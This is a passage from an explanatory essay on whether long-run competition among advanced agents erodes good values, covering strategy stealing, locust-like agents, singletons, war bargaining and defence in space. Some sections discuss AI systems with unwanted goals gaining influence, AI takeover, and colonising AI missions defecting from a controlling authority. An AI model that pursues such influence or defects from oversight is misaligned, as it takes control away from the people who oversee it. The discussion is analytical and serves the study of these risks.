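The artistic rats could also have stopped making art until they had won. Rats can't plan like that, but advanced agents might. Shulman made this argument about space in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thought the two would be almost equally competitive, because the Eudaimonians could send out the same sort of probes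 as the Locusts and wait until there was no more territory to win before creating happy lives.

The Eudaimonians' probes would need to carry an extra instruction to create happy lives later. But any probe would already need an AI program, star maps and a vast technical library. Shulman suggested that the instruction might add a billionth to the data and, because the data would be a small part of the probe's mass, slow travel by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. Collisions with meteorites and variations in the distance between stars would make far more difference.

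Because the universe is expanding, all but the nearest few billion light-years are out of reach, and the Eudaimonians and Locusts would run out of reachable space long before a speed difference of one part in a trillion mattered. If space were unlimited, even that difference would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

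Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would sometimes have to waste resources too, for example by dismantling whole solar systems to speed up later probes. They would do this only while it increased the resources they could eventually turn into good lives. As empty space ran out, they would have less and less reason to waste resources. If they split the universe evenly with their competitors, without waste, the outcome could be half as good as if they had all of it.

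Hanson replied that this could work for colonists who controlled a large share of the original frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Shulman seems right if engineers can reliably fix a probe's goals, but that is far from certain.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general version of the argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He denied that evolution favours selfishness as such, because anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever their motive, has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers. For example, someone who wants a universe full of happy people would keep rivals from taking all the territory before turning to making people happy.

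Christiano argued that selection among machines that planned ahead and copied their goals exactly would favour patience but wouldn't otherwise discriminate between values. Patience could be an advantage because, for example, parents who care about the future may have more children in order to influence it. He gave two reasons why selection has worked differently in the past. Animals act on drives rather than distant goals, so the ones that spread are those whose drives happen to make them gather resources and multiply. Humans also can't pass on their values accurately. Children grow up with values of their own, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff whose values gradually pull it back towards those of the general population.

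He therefore expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He also thought altruists would produce most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because selfish agents would have little reason to create large, happy populations.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave a more precise version. Suppose AI systems with unwanted goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI systems. By symmetry, each group should expect as much influence over the future as the AI systems, so people should expect 99% of the total.

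Taylor's argument works only if each group of people can do whatever the AI systems can do. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a matching strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. In the simplest case, if an AI can get rich by making certain investments, an AI working for people can make the same investments and give them the profits.

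Sometimes only agents whose values are in the majority can copy a competitor's strategy effectively. For example, preferring to do business with those who share one's values helps an agent much more when those values are common than when they are rare.

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considered alignment the most important, because people can't copy a strategy that depends on powerful AI if they can't get powerful AI to work for them. In another, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99% care about the world, so they can't credibly make the same threat.

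People also want things besides influence over the distant future. If the AI systems start with 1% of the resources and invest all of it, while people invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems will provide 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the total investment. Christiano thought this would be a one-time advantage, and that the majority might take some of it back by taxing savers.

He concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. He also noted that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, since it can stop the minority instead.

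### Tomasik's doubts

Tomasik thinks Shulman and Christiano make a plausible case that competition won't eliminate altruism entirely. But he expects altruists to remain a minority, because corporations, governments and rich individuals can plan strategically too. He doubts that thinking a million years ahead would help anyone displace them. If advanced AI became the main source of power, for example, today's rich egoists would invest in the companies that build it.

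Egoists could also become more patient. Christiano expected preferences about one's own life to lose out to preferences about the distant future. But someone who expects to live for billions of years has selfish reasons to care about events millions of years from now. This is a strong objection to Christiano's optimism about altruism, though not to strategy stealing. If selection favours patience itself, a patient egoist should do as well as a patient altruist, and competition would leave the balance between them roughly unchanged.

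Tomasik adds that much present altruism comes from emotions that people don't adopt as part of a long-term plan, and competition may weed those emotions out. He is wary of any purely theoretical argument for a dramatic change, because it is often easy to construct an equally convincing argument for the opposite. As a starting point, he guesses that the mix of selfish and altruistic forces in the distant future will look something like the mix among powerful people today.

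### Burning a galaxy for 1% more speed

Strategy stealing works best against a rival that wants resources for some further purpose. The usual example is a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. It has to gather and protect resources just as a utilitarian would, and the two behave differently only at the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds.

Carlsmith is more worried about locust-like agents, which value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose colonists who reach a new galaxy can burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would both hate to do this, so they could agree not to. Locust-like agents would refuse such an agreement because they want to burn galaxies.

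A 1% advantage in speed would be worth far more than 1% of the galaxies. Suppose two rivals start at the same time, a distance D apart, and each galaxy belongs permanently to whoever gets there first. If one rival is k times as fast as the other, the slower one arrives first only inside a ball of radius

kD / (k² − 1).

If they start a million light-years apart and k is 1.01, the radius is about 50 million light-years. If colonists can reach everything within 5 billion light-years, the slower rival gets about a millionth of it. With Shulman's difference of one part in a trillion, the ball would be far larger than the reachable universe, and the slower rival would get about half. (The calculation ignores the expansion of space and assumes that the faster colonists can fly past their rival's territory.)

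Good agents could burn their galaxies too. If they burned every galaxy within nine-tenths of their maximum range and spared the rest, they would keep pace for most of the race and have 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of their galaxies left. But they would lose 73% of what they were racing for, while the locusts would lose nothing they value.

Nobody knows whether burning a galaxy would make a probe that much faster. Sandberg's calculations suggest that extra energy adds very little speed once a probe is close to the speed of light, and Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics. If the gain were a billionth instead of 1%, Shulman's argument would hold up fairly well.

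### Other ways copying could fail

Moral constraints are another disadvantage for agents with good values. A paperclip maximiser would lie, cheat and steal whenever that helped, while a good agent might refuse. And if the most productive workforce consisted of suffering minds, or the most effective state was a tyranny, a good agent couldn't copy its rivals without causing the kind of harm it wanted to prevent.

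Carlsmith argues that the success of liberal countries over dictatorships, which people sometimes cite as evidence that good values are competitive, covers only about a hundred years and a small sample of possible political systems. Repeated games give better grounds for thinking that the benefits of honesty towards powerful partners can offset its disadvantages, but kindness to the helpless may still put an agent at a disadvantage.

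An AI that values people may also be at a disadvantage because it has to keep them alive. A rival could exploit this by threatening to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano points out that machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. If necessary, people could be put into storage and revived once the danger had passed, but he thinks most people would be very unhappy with a world where they needed to do that.

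Changing people's minds could be as effective as killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by persuading the owner. Owners could protect themselves by talking to almost nobody, but few would accept that. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano imagines that people might be easier to convert to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler values.

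An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the precautions against value drift and accept every useful upgrade. But if its successors' values change, its own values don't prevail either. The successors that spread will be those whose values happen to promote growth, so a population of such agents might gradually become locust-like even if none started that way. Christiano worries less about value drift between human generations. Our own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, and he is inclined to trust our descendants in the same way.

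A reader of Carlsmith's talk on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a race to launch space probes would disadvantage agents who take time for caution and reflection. The size of this disadvantage depends on where the rivals start. Christiano notes that humanity as a whole would lose very little by delaying colonisation for decades, since astronomical changes take far longer. But if two rivals launch equally fast probes from the same planet, the one that leaves a decade later will find every star already taken.

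Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, raised a related problem in the comments on Christiano's essay. People make many mistakes about how to get what they want. An AI that defers to its owner's judgement may act on those mistakes, while a rival system pursues its own goals without them. Christiano replied that owners needn't give detailed orders. They could tell the AI to gain influence they can use later and to keep them in control. This would avoid many mistakes, although they would still need to recognise whether they were in control.

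A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these disadvantages could affect either side. A bad agent might also have rules it won't break or fragile things to protect. Carlsmith conceded that his method was slightly unfair, because he could search all possible sets of values for one that beats good values, and real competition might never produce the set he picked. He still thought moral constraints were a cause for concern, because an agent with good values would have to act quite ruthlessly to match every possible rival.

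Another questioner pointed out that nobody is a pure locust today. Carlsmith replied that there is still pressure in that direction. People and organisations often start by wanting money or power for some purpose and come to want them for their own sake. If those who make that change grow slightly faster, competition can produce increasingly locust-like agents without anyone designing them.

### Why the odds on defence matter

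The reader who raised the race to launch probes also disagreed with Carlsmith about how much locusts would destroy. The reader thought there was perhaps an 80% chance of defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding resources is much easier than seizing them. On that view, leaving locusts unchecked might reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%.

If defence is easy, a good agent can protect its galaxies with a small share of its resources and use the rest as it likes. If attack is easy, it has to keep building weapons for as long as the locusts do. Carlsmith points out that the locusts wouldn't want to end such an arms race, because they would be happy to turn everything into weapons. He has often heard people say they are confident that defence will dominate in space, and their confidence surprises him.

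The 20% figure also assumes that locusts would take almost nothing if defence did dominate. But cheap defence protects only what an agent already holds, and locusts might win the race for unclaimed space. If they would destroy a share x of the value in a defence-dominant universe and all of it otherwise, the expected loss is

0.2 + 0.8x.

If locusts would take none of the territory before anyone else reached it (x = 0), the loss is 20%. If they would take half, the loss rises to 60%. The 80% estimate is one person's judgement and the formula is very simple, but it shows that even confidence in defence isn't enough to dismiss the problem unless locusts would also be slow, rare or late.

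The same reader mentioned the danger of vacuum decay. Some physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state, and that the collapse would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If a small group could trigger this, good agents would need to prevent it everywhere, however well they defended their own galaxies. Christiano lists a similar problem, that agents who don't mind risking the world can use productive but dangerous methods that cautious agents won't.

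### What might survive in a fully competitive world?

So far, "losing" has meant that agents with good values end up with few resources. That would matter less if the world their competitors created were still worth having. Answering audience questions, Carlsmith called the word "locusts" loaded and wondered whether "power maximisers" would be fairer. Locusts that spread between the stars would need spaceships, so they would presumably be very intelligent and keep learning. They might also produce a great variety of forms, and Carlsmith suggests that people might have mixed feelings about such a world, as they do about nature.

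Carlsmith's pessimistic argument is that when agents optimise hard for only one of two different things, more of that one eventually stops bringing more of the other, even if the two used to go together. Suppose a worker is most productive with three weeks off a year but would like twelve. Employers who compete for profit will settle on three weeks, and will drop even those once somebody builds a worker that needs no holiday. Carlsmith worries that consciousness might be like those three weeks, kept only until someone finds a way to do the work without it.

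He is least pessimistic about consciousness, since any mind that can model itself and the world might be conscious. If so, competition couldn't remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities. He is less confident that pleasure would survive, though it might be connected with getting what one wants. Some people think beauty follows from function, as in a gazelle, but missiles are also functional and he doesn't find them very beautiful.

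The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more optimistic case in a December 2025 workshop talk, later posted as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. He observed that plankton live under severe Malthusian competition in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, much as doves do better in the hawk-dove game when hawks are common.

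Millidge argued that human values came from the same kind of competition. Affection and friendship help animals get support when they are in trouble. Play and curiosity lead them to explore, while anger helps them punish cheats. Many mammals have similar traits, so he thinks competing AI systems might develop recognisable versions too. He doesn't think removing competition would give better results, because populations without selection tend to drift in strange directions that nobody values.

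He said this holds only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that coalitions can restrain anyone who cheats. They also need to gain from trade, remember one another and communicate well. They can't have unlimited computing power, which is perhaps the least obvious condition. On his account, a rule such as "don't steal" is a shortcut for people who can't work out the consequences of every theft. An AI that could work them out might cooperate most of the time without having any values in the ordinary sense. AI systems might also be able to merge or read each other's minds, which would change the reasons for cooperating in ways that are hard to predict.

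Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to Millidge's talk. One reader distinguished between valuing a friend for the friend's own sake and cooperating because it is currently useful. People often drop habits that are no longer useful, as a child stops asking for lifts after learning to drive. An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its partner as soon as it no longer does, even if the two have behaved like friends for centuries. The reader added that a sufficiently capable AI could explore the world as part of a plan and wouldn't need to feel curious.

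Another reader compared such agents to corporations, which have reputations and can keep agreements. This is useful to people, but a world of only corporations would be dead. A third pointed out that the human record of cooperation looks much worse if it includes how people have treated other species.

One reader also appealed to what Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", here the view that no natural force reliably produces goodness. The reader agreed with Millidge that freedom from competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, but argued that competition doesn't either. Millidge mostly accepted this, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. He still thought many starting points might lead to cooperation, but conceded that the cooperation might not include humans or preserve the values people now call good.

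That concession removes much of the disagreement. Cooperation among powerful agents would probably persist, but genuine friendship is harder to predict. If agents could inspect each other's minds, they might prefer partners who cared about them for their own sake, since such partners would be less likely to betray them, so competition could favor real loyalty. But binding contracts might prevent betrayal more easily, and neither loyalty nor contracts would help anyone who had nothing to offer.

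A questioner suggested to Carlsmith that market competition rewards goodness, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. He answered that markets respond to what buyers want in proportion to their wealth. If the buyers were two unconscious machines, one collecting staples and the other paperclips, they could make excellent trades with each other, but nobody would be there to enjoy the result.

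Consciousness could also make a competitive world worse, because if every capable mind is conscious, the losers will be too. Tomasik notes that suffering seems important to fast learning, so minds under pressure to learn quickly might suffer a great deal. He adds that ending Darwinian competition wouldn't necessarily end suffering, since a civilisation at peace might still run simulations of wild nature or train minds with painful signals. On balance, he would still feel better about a future without such competition.

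Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how these uncertainties will resolve. He thinks the chance that completely unconstrained competition would be terrible is high enough that nobody should simply allow it. He also thinks the best futures would probably need to prevent or restrict at least some kinds of competition, especially from agents with locust-like values.

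## Could intelligent life stop or steer selection, and at what cost?

Bostrom examined whether anyone could limit competition, assuming that it would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, those that keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. He argued that nothing in evolutionary theory prevents people from intervening, but he saw only two ways to do it. They could keep the agents that would outcompete eudaemonic ones from arising, or they could change society so that eudaemonic agents leave more descendants.

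### Preventing unwanted variants

Accurate copying would prevent random mutation, but learning, upgrades and new ideas could still produce new kinds of agent. To stop this, a society might have to ban self-experimentation and any change in how it was organised. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

The ban would also come too late for anyone alive today who already wants to make many copies of themselves. Prevention could work only after such people were gone from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about.

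Prevention also has to succeed every time. If each of ten billion minds had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of turning into a tireless self-copier, about ten would appear every year, and one might be enough to take over. Bostrom therefore treats preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values, only as a supplement to other measures.

### Changing what is fit

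The second way would make those ten self-copiers a year fairly harmless, because they would leave fewer descendants than their neighbours. Laws are part of the environment that determines fitness. A tax break for large families, for example, raises the fitness of people who want many children. Bostrom objects to calling such policies help for the weak and unfit, since how a society is organised partly determines who is fit.

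His example is the mindless outsourcers, which rent modules to think for them. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be wasteful if outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and to subsidise minds that don't outsource their thinking. Outsourcers would still do the jobs where their advantage was largest. They could make eudaemonic agents richer, so the government would need to restrain only those that threatened to crowd eudaemonic agents out.

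Suppose outsourcers and eudaemonic agents each start with half the world's wealth, which they use to copy themselves. Outsourcers' wealth grows by 6% a year and eudaemonic agents' by 4%. After a century, eudaemonic agents hold only 13% of the wealth. Now suppose a government takes 1% of the outsourcers' wealth each year and divides it among the eudaemonic agents in proportion to what they own.

| Eudaemonic share of wealth | Growth of outsourcers | Growth of eudaemonic agents |
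|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 4.7% |

The shares stay at half each. A fixed tax rate corrects small disturbances, because if the eudaemonic share falls, the tax pays for a larger subsidy per eudaemonic agent and the share recovers.

The scheme's weakest point may be deciding who deserves the subsidy, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. If inspectors looked for jokes, music and talk of feelings, outsourcers that learned to imitate these cheaply would collect the subsidy too, and selection would favour whatever passed the inspection.

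### Could the market do it?

People who value friendship and music can spend their own money on them, and governments don't usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could likewise look after themselves in a free market.

Property may not stay safe, because outsourcers that became very powerful could seize what others owned or lobby for laws that favoured them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfectly secure property rights wouldn't protect stars that nobody owns yet.

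Values may not last either. Suppose 2% of eudaemonic agents lose their taste for leisure in each generation, while 1% of the others acquire it. Even if both groups grow equally fast, the eudaemonic share will settle at one third, where as many agents lose the taste as acquire it.

The survival of eudaemonic agents is also a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they paid for it. A million people might each be willing to give $100 to guarantee that such agents exist in the far future, and a fund might be able to guarantee it for $50 million, or $50 each. But each person would see that their own $50 makes almost no difference and spend it on something else, so the fund would fail. The same people might vote for a tax that made everyone contribute.

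### Does it take a singleton?

One country could adopt such a tax, but its rivals might not. Selection between countries would then replace selection among the minds inside the first country. In the example, the taxed economy grows by 5% a year, while a rival made up entirely of outsourcers grows by 6%. If the two start at the same size, the rival is 2.6 times as large after one century and over 100 times as large after five centuries.

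Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single highest power, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. He says this power could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that people enforce on one another. According to Tomasik, Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not end up under a singleton.

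A singleton would still have to keep control of colonists thousands of light-years away. Bostrom suggests giving each colonising mission a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to build successors with the same desire. Safety standards would rise as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero.

The risk of defection has to fall fast enough for its total over all generations to stay small; approaching zero isn't quite enough. Suppose the first generation of colonists has a 10% chance of defecting. If the risk halves with every generation, a line of colonists has about an 81% chance of never defecting. If the risk is instead 10% divided by the number of the generation, it also approaches zero, but defection becomes more likely than not after about 530 generations and is certain eventually. An empire with many lines of colonists needs none of them to defect.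 He adds that a singleton could postpone settling space until it had solved this problem.

One argument in his own paper challenges the claim that only a singleton would work. In what he calls a "detour", he asks what would happen if property rights broke down and advanced agents fought over resources. He thinks they would probably form several mixed coalitions that competed for members, rather than divide neatly into eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic sides. Unlike plants, these agents could bargain for protection, and some eudaemonic agents might join the eventual winning coalition on good terms. If mind-scanning let everyone prove that their loyalty was permanent, the coalition couldn't turn on these members afterwards.

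Eudaemonic agents might therefore survive without anyone having planned a singleton. Bostrom replies that the victorious alliance would in effect be a singleton, and that creating one directly would avoid the war. But this makes the claim that only a singleton could succeed partly a matter of definition. If any stable arrangement that restrains everyone counts as a singleton, a network of treaties among a hundred independent powers might count too. Read that way, the claim is much less alarming than if it meant the world needs a single government.

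The argument also assumes that a power that falls behind economically will eventually lose what it has. If a small country could defend its territory with few resources against a neighbour 100 times its size, it could keep its tax for as long as it liked.

Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong defensive advantage could each let humanity avoid an evolutionary future, which almost nobody would have chosen.

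### How a world government might arise

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. Assadi notes, as a reason to expect one, that the largest organised units have grown over time, from single cells to animals in the major evolutionary transitions, and from bands of foragers to superpowers. But no state has ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last to keep its bans in force. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years, a government that broke up after a million would have ruled for a thousandth of that time.

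Countries might form a world government voluntarily. International bodies today mostly rely on rewards and mild penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it believes are building weapons. Hanson has argued that national elites are merging into a world elite whose shared opinions could come to work like a government, and he cites the similarity of regulations across countries. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says he has grown less convinced of this trend. Elites seem to have grown together and apart more than once. Medieval scholars across Europe shared Latin and the Church, and before the First World War, several European thrones belonged to grandchildren of Queen Victoria or their spouses.

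A new ideology could also do it. Someone in the year 600 asking which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires, and would not have foreseen Islam.

The other route is conquest, which could follow if one country's economy suddenly outgrew the rest. Assadi says the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure seems too high. Britain's output relative to everyone else's rose about 17-fold, from 1:99 to 15:85, and another 17-fold rise would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Even that might not be enough for conquest if the others had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

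### Why rivals fail to make deals

If no single government emerges, rival powers could still agree to limit what they all do. They would face the same obstacles as countries trying to avoid a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight when both sides know beforehand that they will lose soldiers and money. They could have avoided those losses by agreeing in advance to whatever outcome the war would produce.

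Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100 billion. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side $10 billion. The first expects 60 − 10 = $50 billion from war, and the second expects 40 − 10 = $30 billion. Any division that gives the first country between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both than fighting. More generally, if the first side wins with probability p and the costs are c₁ and c₂, as shares of the prize, both prefer to give it any share between

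p − c₁ and p + c₂.

This range always exists if war is costly and both sides agree on p. Fearon argues that two mechanisms can still lead rational leaders to fight.

One reason countries may fail to reach a peaceful settlement is private information. Suppose the first country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%. It now expects $80 billion from war, but the second country still believes the odds are 60% and will offer at most $70 billion. The first could reveal the weapon, but its rival might then find a way to counter it. It could claim to have a weapon without revealing it, but a country without one would have reason to say the same, so its rival has little reason to believe the claim.

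The other mechanism is a commitment problem. Suppose both sides agree on the odds and settle on a 60:40 division, but holding the extra land would raise the first country's chance of winning a later war to 90%. The second would then expect $10 billion − $10 billion = $0 from fighting, so the first could demand everything. The second country foresees this and does better to fight now, for an expected $30 billion. Both would prefer the 60:40 division if the first country could commit to it.

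Some issues seem impossible to divide, such as which prince should sit on a throne. Fearon finds this a less convincing cause of war, because states can usually add payments, link the issue to others or take turns.

Commitment problems are probably the greater threat to any long-lasting agreement to restrain competition, because the balance of power will keep changing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to a race for artificial superintelligence. A state close to winning the race might promise to share the benefits, but its rivals can't be sure it will keep the promise once they are too weak to enforce it, so they have a reason to attack first.

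### Alanya, escrow and treaty bots

Groups can sometimes enforce this kind of restraint without a government, though many people assume they can't. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people who shared a resource preserved it without a state managing it or dividing it into private property. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people would ruin a shared resource unless a state did one or the other.

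Assadi describes the fishery at Alanya, in Turkey, where in the 1970s the local fishers listed everyone with a licence and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and anyone whose spot was taken was there to see it and had a strong reason to object.

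Villagers in Switzerland and Japan have shared land under similar rules for centuries. Countries have also cooperated without a world government to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Strong coordination is therefore possible without a ruler, at least on a small scale or for a single problem.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends. The fishers were neighbours who met every day and could easily see a boat in the wrong place. A company that secretly ran a billion forbidden copies of a mind might harm nobody in particular for years. The fishers also lived in a country with police and courts, even if they didn't rely on them, so no fisher could hope to win by conquering the others.

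Several proposals are meant to supply what Alanya had naturally. Assadi mentions better lie detectors and zero-knowledge proofs as ways to deal with private information. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might use one to prove it had no more than 500 warheads without revealing where they were. Trusted inspectors might also work. Most countries let the Red Cross work on their territory during a war because they don't think it spies for anyone.

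To commit to an agreement, countries could put money in escrow with a third party, which would keep it if they broke the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties. The settlement of claims between the United States and Iran after the 1979 revolution is a partial precedent. The two countries set up a joint tribunal, which paid successful American claimants out of Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says the arrangement seems to have worked fairly well.

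Escrow works only if a cheater would expect to lose more than it gains. If a country would gain $50 billion by cheating and has an 80% chance of being caught and losing its deposit, the deposit has to exceed 50/0.8 = $62.5 billion. No deposit is large enough if cheating could win permanent control of the world, because the winner could take the money back. All the parties also have to trust whoever holds the deposits not to steal them.

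Some writers on the future suggest that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement whatever their makers later wanted. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't hidden something in the design. In 2015 a programming competition, the Underhanded C Contest, asked entrants to write software that would check whether an object was really a warhead, for use in a nuclear disarmament treaty. The software had to let one side cheat without expert readers noticing. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

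Programming languages that let people prove what a program does would make such tricks harder, though the parties could still misunderstand what they had proved. A robot strong enough to punish a superpower would also be close to a world government, with many of the same dangers.

Advanced AI systems might find this easier if they could read one another's code and rewrite their own so that they had to keep a promise. Assadi doubts that anyone should be confident of this. If future systems are larger versions of today's neural networks, their code may be nearly as hard to interpret as a brain.

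Agreement would also be easier if rivals wanted less from each other. People usually value each extra dollar less as they get richer, so two billionaires have less reason than two paupers to risk their lives for each other's money. Some disagreements might also fade as people learned more about which policies work, or if moral enquiry led everyone to similar conclusions. But Assadi points out that human psychology might change, and people might no longer lose interest in further wealth as they get richer. Selection could well cause this change by favouring agents that are never satisfied, so it would be risky to rely on contentment to stop selection.

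### Defence by distance

A strong defensive advantage would make agreements unnecessary. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean had no better weapons than foragers elsewhere, but they kept their way of life while farmers replaced foragers on the mainland. Assadi suggests this was because no farmers could reach them.

Space might protect its settlers in the same way, because attackers have to cross great distances and defenders might see them coming. But a planet can't dodge, projectiles can come from any direction, and even a small projectile can do enormous damage. The table gives the energy of a one-tonne projectile launched from ten light-years away, and the warning time if the defenders see the launch. For comparison, the largest nuclear weapon ever tested released about 50 megatons.

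| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning | Energy on impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 years | 110 megatons |
| 50% | 10 years | 3,300 megatons |
| 99% | 5 weeks | 130,000 megatons |

The warning time shrinks so much because the projectile follows close behind the light from its own launch. Gwern Branwen's essay *Colder Wars*, which came up in the Hear This Idea interview, adds that victims may not know who attacked them, so they can't credibly threaten to retaliate. That would favour striking first. But settlers could spread across many small moving habitats, which would be harder to hit than a planet. Assadi has no strong view on whether space favours attack or defence, and there doesn't seem to be enough evidence to form one.

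The expansion of the universe offers firmer protection. In the early 1930s, Arthur Eddington expected the universe to become "virtually a number of disconnected universes" as galaxies separated too fast for light to pass between them (quoted in *A Cosmic Archipelago*). According to *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today. Nothing that leaves here now could ever reach them.

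Assadi, citing Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), says that groups of galaxies will be cut off from one another in tens of billions of years. A civilisation alone in its group would then have no outside competitors.

Expansion will probably take longer to isolate neighbouring galaxy groups from each other. Once it has settled into its long-run pattern, distances between groups will double about every 12 billion years. Light will be able to cross the gap to a group now 12 million light-years away until that group is about 17 billion light-years away. Reaching that distance, about 1,400 times the current one, takes ten and a half doublings, or roughly 125 billion years. Early in that period, colonists travelling at a tenth of light speed could cross the gap in about 120 million years.

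Isolation would therefore come long after any race for nearby galaxies was over, and it would protect the winners whatever they valued. Shulman's Eudaimonians could put off creating happy lives until then, but the wait would be extraordinarily long. Isolation also wouldn't separate rivals inside the same group of galaxies, because gravity holds such groups together. *Philosophical aspects of modern cosmology* (2014) explains that they don't expand with the rest of the universe.

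### A lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Multiplying illustrative figures of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 gives 0.12, or 12%. A 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first would lower this to 12% × 0.8 = 9.6%.

He wants to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility, not to argue for a particular estimate. Three equal probabilities multiply to less than 1% only if each is below about 21.5%. Someone would therefore have to be at least 78% sure of a world government, 78% sure of strong coordination if there is no world government, and 78% sure of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. Few people have good grounds for even one of those beliefs.

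The probabilities also depend on one another. Strong defences would make world conquest harder, so someone who expects them should usually raise the first probability and lower the third.

The result is a lower bound because a world government might fail to control competition, or might not try. But it also rests on the questionable assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. If agents with different values can copy one another's strategies, as Shulman and Christiano argued, competition needn't change the balance of values much, though it could still waste resources. Technology might keep changing too fast for any practice to take over. Cultural drift might lead to a future that neither choice nor competition explains. Or competition might produce a world that people would have been happy to choose, as Millidge hopes.

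Suppose an evolutionary future has a 70% chance of happening if all three conditions fail. The formula's 12% then falls to 8.4%. If such a future also has a 10% chance of happening when at least one condition holds, that adds 0.1 × 88% = 8.8%, for a total of 17.2%. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives, so the formula is better treated as a list of things to think about than as a firm minimum.

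### Would it be worth preventing?

Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" covers evolutionary futures in which competition permanently destroys much of what could have been valuable. Assadi considers whether this would be an existential risk, which Bostrom defined as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Under that definition, a pleasant future can still count as a catastrophe if a vastly better one was possible. People who don't think we have a duty to create as much value as possible may find the label too strong for a world whose inhabitants are content.

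Even a large risk may not deserve much effort if nobody can reduce it. Assadi measures tractability as how much the best effort people could reasonably make would lower the risk, compared with no effort. If the best effort cut the risk from 12% to 11%, tractability would be one percentage point. He suspects tractability is low. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop competition will probably achieve little, like other decisions.

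In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that events this century could permanently affect how good the future is, even if humanity survives either way. AI systems could keep enforcing one set of rules, leaders might live indefinitely, and whoever settles space first might be able to keep what they take. The past is a poor guide because earlier rulers died and their successors wanted different things.

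If he is right, selection may not determine the long-run future, because a group that gained control early could do so before slower competitive pressures had much effect. Present decisions, good or bad, might then matter much more than Assadi's argument suggests.

### What control could cost

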